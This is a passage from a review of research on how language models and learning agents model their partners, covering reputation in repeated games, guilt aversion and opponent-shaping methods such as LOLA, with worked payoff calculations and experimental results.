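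Ackerman reports that in that condition, models older than GPT-5 failed every task. Their most common error was to tell the answerer the contents whether or not this helped. Two control experiments on the seven weakest models still available suggest that they had trouble turning a known belief into a suitable action, which is a failure of functional theory of mind. These models correctly answered 79% of questions about the content of a teammate's false belief, so many could describe the belief. But when Ackerman replaced the story with a plain list of what each character knew, their average score on the true-or-false-belief task rose only from 43% to 50%.

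Newer models did much better at modelling others. Without any written reasoning, GPT-5.2-chat scored 98% on both tasks about a teammate's beliefs. But the gap between newer and older models is less consistent than the summary suggests. Claude Opus 4.6 also scored 98% on the teammate's knowledge but only 60% on true or false belief, while the older GPT-4o scored 90% on the teammate's knowledge. With written reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect on every task.

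To test whether successful models were tracking beliefs, Ackerman lengthened the stories in two ways. Adding events that changed nobody's beliefs had little consistent effect on models answering immediately, but adding changes in what characters believed lowered their scores. This result would be expected if the models update a representation of each character, and is harder to explain if they only react to familiar words.

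### Knowing how one is seen

No model scored notably above chance on the self-knowledge task when it had to act immediately, without written reasoning, and newer models showed no upward trend. In one example, someone puts an apple in a box, and the model's character leaves while the others stay. Without written reasoning, GPT-5 passes instead of asking, as if it still knew what was in the box. With reasoning, it considers that the others could have moved the apple, and it asks its teammate.

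Under these rules, a player who thinks the object has probably not moved should pass, because passing earns a full point if the object is still there, while asking a truthful teammate guarantees a net half point. Ackerman's other control avoids this problem by asking models whether they knew for certain what the container held, with no points at stake. Six models averaged 61.5% on this question, compared with 95% on the same question about their teammate. GPT-5.2-chat and Claude Opus 4.6 each scored 52.5% on the question about themselves.

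Several recent models reached human level on self-knowledge when they could reason in writing first. They tended to succeed when they referred to their character as "I" and to fail when they wrote "you", although some first-person reasoning also ended in the wrong action. Writing may help because once a model has written down its own situation, it can reason about it like any other facts.

To predict how a partner sees it, an agent must similarly treat itself as one character among several and account for which of its actions the partner has seen. Ackerman's task tests a related but simpler ability: whether an agent notices the limits of its own knowledge. The task gives a practical reason to let an agent reason in writing when its partner's view of it matters.

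In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had language models play repeated hide-and-seek, in which the hider picks one of two options and the seeker wins by picking the same one. Some opponents were programs with fixed orders of theory of mind, so the researchers could directly measure an opponent's view of the model as the probabilities it gave to the model's possible next moves.

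GPT-5.4 had to report that probability from the history alone. Its mean squared error was 0.027, about twice the 0.013 it would have had by answering 50% every time. That constant answer is hard to beat because the programs' expectations usually stayed fairly close to 50%. Asking GPT-5.4 for this report first did not reliably improve its forecast of the opponent's move.

When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the opposing program's true beliefs, the share of its choices that matched the best available action rose from 67% to 96%, across 54 decisions. When they gave it the program's exact rules, it calculated the program's move probabilities almost perfectly at 96% of the points tested. GPT-5.4 could use a correct account of its opponent's beliefs but could not reliably infer one from play, whereas Mixtral and Jev made good predictions but failed to act on them.

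A model can learn to play better and still be poor at reporting what its opponent expects. Training the small model Qwen2.5-7B on examples of good moves raised its average score as seeker from −13.5 to 2.3 over 50 rounds against an order-2 program. A version also trained to write out its strategy played better too, but its reports of what the opponent expected were still less accurate than making the same guess every time.

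### Differences between model families

People also vary in how well they read an opponent, so comparing the models with them helps interpret the scores. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses an inspection game. The player is an employee who decides each round whether to work or shirk, and a program plays an employer who decides whether to inspect. The program tracks the employee's choices and accounts for how its own past moves would affect the employee's expectations.

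Over 150 rounds, Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 14.2 points a round, DeepSeek's chat model 18.0 and GPT-4.1 18.5, well below the average for the 67 human players. GPT-5 averaged 26.6, which did not differ significantly from the human average. When the researchers asked the three weaker models to predict the employer's move before choosing their own, their averages rose to 22.4, 25.1 and 27.8, and GPT-4.1 also matched the human average.

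Better prediction cannot explain all of that improvement. GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's move correctly more often than chance, but DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse. Before they were asked to predict, DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 shirked in at least 95% of rounds, which made them easy to exploit. Asking them to predict made them vary their choices, and groups that switched more often also tended to earn more.

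In rock-paper-scissors, Sohail and colleagues compared only DeepSeek and GPT-5 with people. GPT-5 outscored both against opponents of every order, and its scores rose as the opponent's order went from 0 to 2, while those of people and DeepSeek fell. GPT-5 reasoned before answering, which the other models did not do by default, so differences between model families may partly reflect this. The models also saw a written record of the last ten rounds, while people had to remember them.

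GPT-5's success against order-2 opponents is compatible with GPT-5.4's poor reports in hide-and-seek, because a player can choose well against such an opponent without being able to state what it expects. Sohail and colleagues inferred beliefs by fitting mathematical models to GPT-5's choices, whereas Xie and colleagues compared explicit reports with the opponent's actual beliefs.

### The MindGames arena

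In all these experiments, researchers designed the opponents. *MindGames* (2026) describes a competition at the NeurIPS 2025 conference in which language-model agents played one another. Seventy-six teams entered 944 agents in four games.

| Game | Players | What it tests | Final-stage games with an invalid action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | 2 | Guessing how an opponent will divide its troops among battlefields | 8.5% |
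| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | Building trust and spotting betrayal through messages | 0% |
| Codenames | 4, in two teams | Giving one-word clues that a teammate will interpret correctly | 38.6% |
| Secret Mafia | 6 | Hiding a role, or working out who is hiding one | 50.3% |

The figures in the last column affect how reliable the rankings are. In Secret Mafia, the top-ranked agent in the division for small models played 130 games, and an opponent made an error in 129 of them, so the agent could rise by avoiding mistakes while others were eliminated. Codenames rankings also reflect both skill and rule-following. The organisers consider the Blotto and Prisoner's Dilemma rankings more reliable, although the zero for the Prisoner's Dilemma partly reflects a rule that turned invalid moves into cooperation.

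The Prisoner's Dilemma results are still a poor measure of cooperation. An agent won only if its total was the highest of the three, or tied for the highest, so an agent that earned a good total by cooperating could lose to one that had exploited it once. One team found that its trained agents learned to always defect.

After reinforcement learning, the small model Qwen3-8B ranked first across Blotto, Codenames and the Prisoner's Dilemma, ahead of agents that prompted the much larger GPT-5. In Secret Mafia, an untrained model's win rate fell from 25% to 16.7% when one team gave it a module for memory and deduction. The same design won 45% of its games after training on examples from a stronger model. Agents in the informed mafia role also won more than villagers, who had to infer everyone's role from talk and votes. As in the rock-paper-scissors experiments, a model given a description of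 its opponents did not necessarily use it well.

### Remembered text and newer models

The objection that models are repeating remembered text is strongest for the published story tests. Ackerman searched four open training collections, about 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), for twelve distinctive phrases from his game and found that most were rare or absent. Companies do not publish the full training text of their leading models, so the search cannot rule out similar material in that text. But six models answered the false-belief question correctly 99.7% of the time in these new stories, so they are unlikely to have been recalling particular passages. They may still have learned the general form of the puzzle.

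In live play, a model can't look up the answer, because the opponent's next move depends on what the model has just done, but it can still rely on shortcuts. Xie and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model that won by more than 33 points over 50 rounds against an opponent that repeated winning moves and switched after losing. The same model roughly broke even against an order-2 program and lost to GPT-5.4. It had learned a habit that suited one kind of opponent. This is why it is so useful to compare reported and actual beliefs directly, and GPT-5.4 did badly on that measure.

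Scores for modelling others rose quickly between 2024 and 2026, so older failures are weak evidence about current systems. Riemer and colleagues tested open models released up to early 2025, and Sohail and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2025. Ackerman tested models up to GPT-5.4, the Claude 4.6 series and Gemini 3.1, and GPT-5.4 was also the leading model in the hide-and-seek study. Neither study covers later frontier models. The self-knowledge result is more persistent, but it applies to models that must answer without written reasoning, which many agents do not have to do.

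### Agents built to model their partners

Some researchers have added a partner model to the agent itself. Hypothetical Minds, which Cross and colleagues described in 2024, used a language model to write several guesses about another agent's strategy in ordinary sentences. It predicted the other agent's behaviour from each guess, gave more weight to guesses whose predictions came true, and planned around the best one. Mu and colleagues later built a similar adaptive agent, which estimated a partner's order from three fixed options instead of writing open-ended descriptions.

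A written description tends to commit the agent to one account of its partner. In *ToM2Vec*, Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by representing the partner's likely thoughts as ten vectors (lists of numbers) inside the model. During training, two copies of Qwen3-8B act together. The partner writes out its reasoning, and the method takes ten samples of the partner's internal activity along that text. The main agent, which cannot see the reasoning, learns to produce vectors that point in the same directions as those samples. After training, it generates ten vectors from its own observations and keeps them in its context while it reasons and acts.

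In the cooking game Overcooked, this prediction method raised the average score from 94.7 to 106.7. An agent trained to summarize its partner in words scored 97.6, and the order-estimating method of Mu and colleagues scored 98.9. An agent that could see the partner's actual next action and intention scored 117.7, so prediction closed about half of the gap between 94.7 and that score. The method also helped with a partner running on GPT-5.4, which was not used in training.

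The vectors also improved the agent's answers to direct questions about its partner's beliefs, desires and next actions. But the method captures what the partner thinks about the agent only to the extent that the partner's reasoning mentions it, and does not separate this from the rest of that reasoning. Training also requires access to the partner's reasoning in a model with the same internal format.

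In a six-party negotiation, Sivakumaran and colleagues found that the share of games ending in an acceptable deal rose from 62% to 71% with the agent that used vectors to represent its partners. The average score across all parties rose from 54.7 to 59.2, the same increase as with the agent that described its partners in words. The vector agent's extra accuracy therefore brought no further gain to the group, though the agent earned more for itself (65.6 compared with 60.8).

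## Reputation: cooperating in order to be expected to cooperate

A selfish agent may find it worthwhile to open with a cooperative move, giving up points now so that its partner will keep thinking it may be a reciprocator. This is surprising in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round, where two players who are certain of each other's selfishness defect from start to finish. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that a small doubt about one player's type can overturn that result. They wanted to explain why both players in laboratory experiments often cooperate for at least part of the game and earn more than the theory predicts.

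### Keeping a partner in doubt

In Kreps and colleagues' main model, the agent is either selfish or a tit-for-tat player, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. The partner is selfish, which both players know, and believes with probability q that the agent is a tit-for-tat player. Kreps and colleagues treat games of any length, but two- and three-round games with the standard Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs are short enough to work out in full.

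In a two-round game, the partner defects in the second round regardless of what it believes about the agent. A selfish agent therefore gains nothing by cooperating in the first round, so it defects in both. The partner may still want to cooperate in the first round, because a tit-for-tat player would then cooperate in the second, and the partner could exploit it by defecting.

| Partner's first move | Partner's total against tit-for-tat | Partner's total against a selfish agent | Average |
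|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 + 5 = 8 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 7q |
| Defect | 5 + 1 = 6 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 4q |

Cooperating is better for the partner when q exceeds 1/3.

With an extra round at the start, a selfish agent does better by imitating a tit-for-tat player, provided that q exceeds 1/3 and the partner cooperates in round one. If the agent defects at once, it earns 5 but reveals its type, because a tit-for-tat player never opens by defecting. Both players then defect in the last two rounds, and the agent's total is 7. If the agent cooperates instead, it earns 3 and its partner learns nothing about its type, since either type would have cooperated. The partner still assigns probability q to the agent being a tit-for-tat player, which is high enough for it to cooperate again with two rounds left. The agent then defects, earning 5 in round two and 1 in round three, for a total of 9. Compared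 with defecting at once, it loses 2 points in round one and gains 4 in round two.

The partner can anticipate this, which makes round one a good time to exploit the agent. If the partner cooperates in round one, it expects a total of 3 + (1 + 7q), or 4 + 7q. If it defects, it earns 5, and both types of agent defect in round two. The partner can cooperate in round two to get a tit-for-tat player to cooperate again, for an expected total of 5 + 0 + (1 + 4q), or 6 + 4q. Cooperating in round one is at least as good only if q is 2/3 or more.

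When q lies between 1/3 and 2/3, the partner therefore defects, makes amends and defects again. A selfish agent should still start by cooperating. It earns nothing in round one and 5 points when its partner tries to make amends, and it finishes with 6 points, compared with 3 if it had defected from the start.

### Why a small doubt is enough in a long game

To cooperate, the partner must think it more likely that the agent plays tit-for-tat when there are three rounds than when there are two, but in a long game even a small probability is enough. The partner can always cooperate until the agent first defects and then defect forever. This policy is fairly safe because a selfish agent can exploit it only once, so at worst it earns 1 point less than mutual defection throughout. Against a tit-for-tat player, it earns 2 points more in every round. If the probability of tit-for-tat is q and n rounds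 remain, the policy therefore beats mutual defection by at least 2qn − 1 points on average. Even if q is only 1%, this is positive once more than 50 rounds remain.

A selfish agent can share in these gains by playing tit-for-tat itself, because a tit-for-tat player never finishes more than 5 points behind its partner. If it defects first, it earns at most 5 in that round and 1 in each later one. Kreps and colleagues compared these payoffs to calculate how many remaining rounds are enough to guarantee that a selfish agent will play tit-for-tat. With the standard payoffs, their formula gives 2 + 6/q rounds, or 62 when q is 10% and 602 when q is 1%. They also showed that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that depends on q but not on the length of the game, so those rounds become a smaller share of the game as it gets longer.

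These bounds are loose, as Kreps and colleagues acknowledged. At q = 1/2 the formula gives 14 rounds, but in the worked example a selfish agent already imitates tit-for-tat with three rounds left.

Cooperation can survive even if the partner knows that the agent is selfish, as long as the agent isn't sure that the partner knows. The agent then plays tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving its partner, and the partner acts as if it were deceived because it profits too. The same thing happens if the agent knows that its partner knows, but the partner isn't sure that the agent knows this. Cooperation can last until near the end of the game unless the agent's selfishness is common knowledge, meaning that both players know it, know that the other knows it, and so on without limit. Probably few real players cooperate because of the deeper versions of this argument, since simulated negotiators gained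 little from reasoning beyond the second or third order.

Cooperation also depends on what the partner suspects about the agent. Suppose the partner suspects that the agent enjoys mutual cooperation and prefers it to exploiting a cooperator. If the partner is known to be selfish, it will defect in the last round, and an agent that enjoys *mutual* cooperation doesn't want to cooperate alone, so both defect in that round and, by the same reasoning, in every earlier one. A tit-for-tat player is different because it copies its partner's previous move even in the last round, when cooperating can bring no future benefit. If each player suspects that the other enjoys mutual cooperation, they can cooperate until the last few rounds, but Kreps and colleagues found that this game also has equilibria without lasting cooperation.

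In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the theory directly in an experiment and concluded that it seemed to predict behaviour well.

### The commitment bound

Many agents deal with a series of partners who each come only once, as a shop does with tourists. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) studies a long-lived agent whose partners each come once and see everything it has done before. It compares how well this agent can do with how well it could do if it could publicly commit to one action forever. The most that such a commitment could earn is called the Stackelberg payoff. Manea's lecture notes, *Reputation*, define this payoff on the assumption that the partner chooses its best reply to the agent's action and, if several replies are equally good for the partner, picks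 the one that is worst for the agent.

An agent's Stackelberg action is the one it would choose if it could commit to an action in advance and its partners responded knowing this. Levine and Fudenberg proved that, in every Nash equilibrium, a sufficiently patient agent earns nearly as much as it would from that commitment, provided its partners think there is some chance, however small, that it is a type that always takes that action.

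This guarantee is worth little in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A partner who plays once will defect against an agent that always cooperates, so the agent's best commitment is to defect, which gives a Stackelberg payoff of 1. The guarantee matters more in games like the one in Li and Pei (2021), where a firm chooses how much effort to make and each consumer buys its high-end product only if she thinks high effort is likely enough.

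Suppose the firm earns 2 from a high-end sale if it makes a high effort and 3 if it makes a low effort. From a basic sale, it earns 0 with high effort and 1 with low effort. Each customer chooses the high-end product only if she thinks the chance of high effort is above 50%. Low effort always earns the firm 1 more, so in a single encounter the customer expects low effort and buys the basic product, and the firm earns 1. If the firm could commit itself to high effort, the customer would buy the high-end product and the firm would earn 2.

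Now suppose that customers start with a 1% belief that the firm is committed to high effort, and that the firm makes a high effort every time. A customer buys the basic product only if they think the chance of high effort is 50% or less. A committed firm would be certain to make a high effort, so when customers see that effort after such a purchase, the probability they assign to the firm being committed at least doubles, by Bayes's rule. After six doublings the probability is at least 64%, and every later customer buys the high-end product. In any equilibrium, therefore, at most six customers buy the basic product.

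A patient firm can bear this loss. If each period counts 1% less than the one before, the firm's weighted average is at least 1.88 per period, even if the six poor sales come first. If each period counts half as much as the one before, the guaranteed average is only 0.03, and the firm would do better to make a low effort and earn 1 per period.

The guarantee weakens when the record is unreliable. Suppose each report of the firm's effort is wrong 20% of the time. If a customer was only just unwilling to buy the high-end product, a favourable report multiplies the probability they assign to the firm being committed by 1.6, and an unfavourable one multiplies it by 0.4. Evidence still builds up in the firm's favour, but more slowly. If reports are equally likely to be favourable whatever the firm does, or if the firm can write them itself, customers learn nothing from them.

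A partner may also never see the behaviour that would build a reputation. In the trust game, a first player who expects nothing back gives nothing, so the second player can never prove that expectation wrong. Levine and Fudenberg had to modify their result for games where different policies can look the same to observers.

The limit of six poor sales depends on each customer seeing all the earlier evidence. If customers see only the firm's last few actions, even a very patient firm can end up earning no more than it would in a single encounter. A short record is also easy to exploit. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, point out that when learning agents choose partners by their most recent action alone, a defector could cooperate occasionally to attract a partner and then exploit it.

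The agent also needs enough time. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) examines games that can end before a reputation has formed, and finds that the agent is guaranteed its Stackelberg payoff only under stricter conditions. A long-lived partner may also refuse to play its best reply today for the sake of later rounds. *Reputation in perturbed repeated games* derives a payoff guarantee for this case, but it is generally lower than Levine and Fudenberg's.

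### Guilt aversion

So far, the agent has cared about its partner's expectations only because they affect what the partner will do. A guilt-averse agent also dislikes disappointing its partner. It loses utility when the partner gets less than the agent thinks the partner expected.

This can make cooperation worthwhile even in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and it makes the agent's decision depend directly on the partner's model of it. Suppose the partner cooperates and believes the agent will do so with probability p. The partner then expects 3p points, but gets nothing if the agent defects, a disappointment of 3p. Let θ be the number of points the agent loses for each point of disappointment. Defecting is worth 5 − 3pθ to the agent and cooperating is worth 3, so cooperation is better when θ exceeds 2/(3p). If the partner is certain that the agent will cooperate, θ must be above 2/3. If p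 is 1/3, θ must be above 2, and if the partner is certain that the agent will defect, no amount of guilt aversion is enough.

Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020) built guilt-averse learning agents in *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*. Each agent kept one belief about whether its partner would cooperate and another about whether its partner expected *it* to cooperate. It used both beliefs to estimate how much the partner expected to earn. If the partner earned less than that, the agent's reward fell by θ for each point of the shortfall.

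The agents played Stag Hunt, a game with two equilibria. In one version, two hunters earn 40 each if both hunt stag and 20 each if both trap hare. If they choose differently, the hare trapper earns 30 and the stag hunter earns nothing. Hunting stag together is best for both, but trapping hare is safer. Nguyen and colleagues showed that guilt can remove the hare equilibrium. Suppose the partner traps hare but had expected 25. If the agent also traps hare, it earns 20 and its partner gets 5 less than it expected. If the agent hunts stag, it earns nothing but its partner gets 30. The agent prefers to hunt stag if θ is above 4. But if the partner expected only 20, guilt has no effect, because the partner gets that much when both trap hare.

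In simulations of this game, guilt-averse agents that updated their belief about the partner's expectations cooperated more than those that did not. The difference was clearest when both players started out unlikely to cooperate. In a tournament with smaller payoffs, groups of these agents also earned more than groups following Pavlov, a rule that makes cooperation more likely after the two players' choices match and less likely after they differ.

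Nguyen and colleagues set θ to 200 in the first of these experiments, so each point of disappointment reduced an agent's payoff by five times the largest reward in the game. They also assumed that each agent could see whether the other had followed a cooperative policy. The results show that an accurate second-order belief helps an agent that already cares this much about its partner's expectations, but not that a selfish learner would come to care about them.

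### Being identifiable in a group

In a group, a player's record can influence others only if they know whose record it is. McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021) tested this in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, with 120 people and 120 learning agents in groups of five. The groups played Clean Up, a video game in which players earn points by collecting apples from an orchard. The apples stop growing if a nearby river becomes too polluted. Any player can clean the river but has to leave the orchard to do it, so each would rather the others did the cleaning.

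Each human group played seven rounds in which players were identifiable and seven in which they were anonymous. In the identifiable rounds, players had different colours and could see how much each of the others had cleaned. In the anonymous rounds, the other players all looked alike and each person could see only their own total.

| | People, identifiable | People, anonymous | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous |
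|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points earned by the group | 1,227 | 982 | 604 | 339 |
| Time steps spent cleaning | 396 | 337 | 422 | 299 |
| Turn-taking score (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

Identifiable groups of people earned 25% more than anonymous ones, and identifiable groups of agents earned 78% more. The game's settings differed for people and agents, so their totals are not directly comparable. In both cases, identifiable players took turns at the river more often and were less likely to keep to separate stretches of it. McKee and colleagues' statistical analysis linked the increase in turn-taking to about 29% of the gain from identifiability among people and 47% among agents.

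Concern for reputation is a plausible cause. People reported worrying much more about what others thought of their cleaning when they were identifiable than when they were anonymous (an average of 4.0 versus 1.8 on a seven-point scale). But players could also see on the display who had cleaned recently, which makes it easier to arrange turns even if nobody cares about their reputation. Players could also fine one another, and persistent shirkers are easier to fine when others can recognise them.

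The agents' results support a narrower conclusion, because McKee and colleagues built a concern for reputation into the agents' rewards. An agent lost a lot of reward for cleaning less than the group average and a little for cleaning more. In the anonymous condition, it could track cleaning only by nearby agents. The experiment shows that agents with this motive behave like people in several respects when they become identifiable. It doesn't show whether agents would learn to value a good reputation for the points it brings.

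### Learners that ignore a good reputation system

Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) studied that question in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* and got a discouraging answer. Ten agents met in random pairs, and each could give up 1 point to give its partner a larger benefit. Each agent had a label, "good" or "bad", which its partner could see before choosing. The agents learned by Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation and mostly picks the action with the higher estimate.

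A simple system for assigning labels gives an agent credit each time it cooperates and takes credit away each time it defects. Dasgupta and Musolesi explain that this system is unstable because an agent that refuses to help a defector damages its own reputation. Anastassacos and colleagues instead used a rule called stern judging, which gives an agent a good label for cooperating with a good partner or defecting against a bad one. Once every agent cooperates with good partners and defects against bad ones, no agent gains by behaving differently.

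The learners mostly failed to reach that state. When the benefit was 10 times the cost, they achieved about 40% of the possible cooperation. When it was 5 times the cost, stern judging did hardly better than a system that labelled everyone bad. Evolutionary models, in which agents copy whoever is doing well, predict about 70% cooperation in the same conditions.

The labels make cooperation stable, but mutual defection is stable too. An agent gains nothing from a good label if everyone else ignores labels. Early in training, the agents also behave erratically, so a label is weak evidence of what its owner will do next. And each agent learns as if the others' behaviour were fixed, so it doesn't account for how its own actions might change what they learn.

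Anastassacos and colleagues found two ways to increase cooperation. One was to add agents that always cooperated with partners who had good reputations and defected against those with bad ones. Once these fixed agents made up about 20% of the population, the learners reliably came to cooperate. The fixed agents have much the same role as the possible tit-for-tat player in Kreps and colleagues' theory, since they make it worthwhile to look like a reciprocator. But the players in the theory can reason, so they only need to suspect that such agents exist, while these learners had to meet them.

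The other method gave each agent an extra reward based on how well its policy would do against a copy of itself. This raised cooperation to 75% at most, because some agents learned to cooperate with partners labelled "good" and others with partners labelled "bad". The rewards did not specify what either label should mean. Combining the methods, with fixed agents as only 5% of the population, produced at least 90% cooperation.

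The task became much harder when the agents also had to assign the labels. They received no reward for judging others well, and the learners cooperated only 30% of the time even when half the population were fixed agents. Adding the extra reward raised this to 80%. The learners usually settled on the simple labelling rule, in which cooperation is good and defection is bad.

More recent designs let reputation influence how agents learn. In *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (2026), agents try new actions more often when their reputation is worse than their neighbours' and less often when it is better. This gives defectors more chances to discover cooperation and makes cooperators less likely to defect by accident. *Emergence of cooperation* (2026) reports that agents also cooperate more when they use neighbours' reputations in learning,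 but that the population switches abruptly from full cooperation to full defection once the temptation to defect is high enough. In both models, agents play others near them, so cooperators can form clusters more easily than if partners met at random.

Dasgupta and Musolesi conclude from such work that reputation is most effective in combination with other mechanisms. In their simulations, agents cooperated more when they could punish partners they had played against, and more still when they could also see reputations and choose their partners. They cooperated most when third parties could punish too. However, punishment takes points from both sides, and populations that relied on direct punishment earned more in total.

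### A reputation system for language-model agents

Language-model agents can keep a much richer record of one another than a single label. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RepuNet, a system in which an agent writes a short assessment of its partner after each encounter, with a score from −1 to 1, and another of how it thinks others see it. The agent can also pass on gossip about its partner, and it decides whether to stay connected to them for future games.

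Ren and colleagues tested groups of 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini. They instructed some agents to care about the group and others to care about themselves. One task was the Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs. In another, agents decided whether to join a voluntary energy-saving programme. In the third, an investment game, a trustee promised an investor a share of the proceeds and could then break the promise. Each figure below is the average cooperation rate over the last five rounds, across five runs.

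| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Without reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Without either | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Most of the benefit came from the agents' assessments of partners and of themselves, and gossip added only 2 to 4 percentage points. Gossip alone seems to have helped somewhat in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but those results varied widely between runs. The paper's text puts cooperation without reputations below 20%, but its table shows this only for agents that had neither reputations nor gossip.

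The gossip was also kinder than people's typically is, with about 90% of it positive in the energy-saving task. Praise helps agents find good partners, but when they rarely pass on complaints, newcomers get little warning about defectors. This may be one reason gossip added so little.

Agents with low scores lost connections, while those with high scores formed dense clusters, so a good reputation helped an agent keep good partners. But this incentive may not explain the whole effect. Writing about how others see it may remind a language model to behave well, regardless of what it stands to gain. This would fit Ackerman's finding that models reason better about their own situation after writing it down. Ren and colleagues removed the agents' assessments of themselves and of their partners at the same time, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of the incentive from that of the reminder.

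## Shaping a partner that learns

The learning agents that made little use of a good reputation system did not account for how their own actions might change what the others learned. An agent that does account for this can choose actions that influence what its partner learns. Researchers call this opponent shaping, even when the agent aims to cooperate with the "opponent".

### Why independent learners defect

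A naive learner changes its policy to raise its own payoff and treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment. Two naive learners in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma usually end up defecting in every round, although two tit-for-tat players would also be in equilibrium and would earn more. Both learners act more or less at random when training starts, so the partner's next move hardly depends on what the agent just did. Defecting then raises the agent's payoff in the current round, as in the one-shot game, and has almost no effect on its later payoffs. As both learn to defect, there are fewer and fewer rounds in which rewarding cooperation could raise an agent's payoff.

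A simpler game makes the process easy to calculate. The partner moves first and cooperates with probability y. The agent always answers defection with defection, and it returns a cooperative move with probability x. With the standard payoffs, the agent's average payoff V₁ and the partner's average payoff V₂ are:

V₁ = 1 + y(4 − 2x)

V₂ = 1 + y(3x − 1)

Suppose x and y both start at one half. Raising x reduces the agent's payoff by 2y per unit, so a naive agent lowers it. The partner gains from cooperating while x is above one third, so it raises y at first, then lowers it once x falls below that. Both end up always defecting. The agent never takes into account that its partner stopped cooperating because x fell.

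### Looking one learning step ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, gave agents a way to take this into account. Their method, LOLA, predicts the partner's next learning step and evaluates the agent's payoff after that step. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the agent's policy and the partner's. The gradients ∇₁ and ∇₂ measure how fast a quantity changes as θ₁ or θ₂ changes. A naive partner moves θ₂ in the direction that raises its own payoff, with a step size of η:

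Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂

The agent wants a high payoff after this step, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). For a small step, this is approximately:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∇₂V₁

The added term multiplies the change in the partner's policy by how much such a change benefits the agent. The agent can influence this term because the partner's incentives, and therefore Δθ₂, depend on how the agent behaves. Taking the gradient with respect to θ₁ gives the direction in which a LOLA agent changes its policy:

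∇₁V₁ + η (∇₁∇₂V₂) · ∇₂V₁

Here ∇₁V₁ is the naive update. The factor ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how a change in the agent's policy affects what the partner has an incentive to learn, and ∇₂V₁ measures how a change in the partner's policy affects the agent's payoff. Foerster and colleagues simplify the formula by ignoring that ∇₂V₁ also depends on θ₁.

In the simple game, the naive update is −2y, the partner's incentive to cooperate rises by 3 per unit of x, and the agent gains 4 − 2x per unit of y. The LOLA direction is therefore −2y + 3η(4 − 2x), which is −1 + 9η when x and y are both one half. From that point, the agent starts to reciprocate more if η is above 1/9. If η is above 1/3, the direction is positive for all values of x and y, so the agent learns to reciprocate every time, the partner learns to cooperate, and they each get 3.

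Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, 0 for defecting on a cooperator and −3 for cooperating with a defector. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 a round and pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06. By the researchers' measure, the LOLA learners played tit-for-tat 81% of the time. The same measure gave 20.8% for naive learners, though they must have cooperated very rarely to average so close to −2.

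A separate set of runs paired different kinds of learner:

| Agent | Partner | Agent's average | Partner's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA | Naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| LOLA | Second-order LOLA | −1.14 | −1.17 |

A learner does better with LOLA than with naive learning, whether its partner uses LOLA or naive learning. Second-order LOLA, which assumes that its partner uses LOLA, left both players slightly worse off than ordinary LOLA did.

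These figures come from agents that knew each other's policies exactly. In a harder task, the Coin Game, two agents collected red and blue coins. An agent gained 1 point for any coin it took, but if the coin was the other agent's colour, the other agent lost 2 points. Naive learners took coins of either colour. LOLA learners chose their own colour about 80% of the time when they had access to each other's parameters, and about 60% of the time when they had to estimate those parameters from each other's moves.

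### When both learners expect the other to yield

LOLA assumes that its partner is naive, which is false whenever two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) therefore calls the method inconsistent and describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt.

The tandem game, which Alistair Letcher and colleagues introduced in 2018, shows how this can hurt both sides. Each player chooses a number and receives twice that number minus the square of the two numbers' sum. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2021) works out where different learners settle. Two naive learners settle on numbers that add up to 1, for a combined payoff of 0. Each LOLA learner raises its own number, expecting the other to lower its own in response. If each assumes that its partner learns with a step size of 0.1, the sum settles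 at about 1.31 and the combined payoff is about −0.82.

Letcher and colleagues proposed a correction, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), which weakens the shaping term where it would pull the agent away from such stable points. Two SOS learners do better in the tandem game than two LOLA learners, but a LOLA learner can exploit an SOS learner. Two developers choosing learning rules for their agents therefore face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both would be better off if both chose SOS, but each gains by choosing LOLA.

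### Longer horizons

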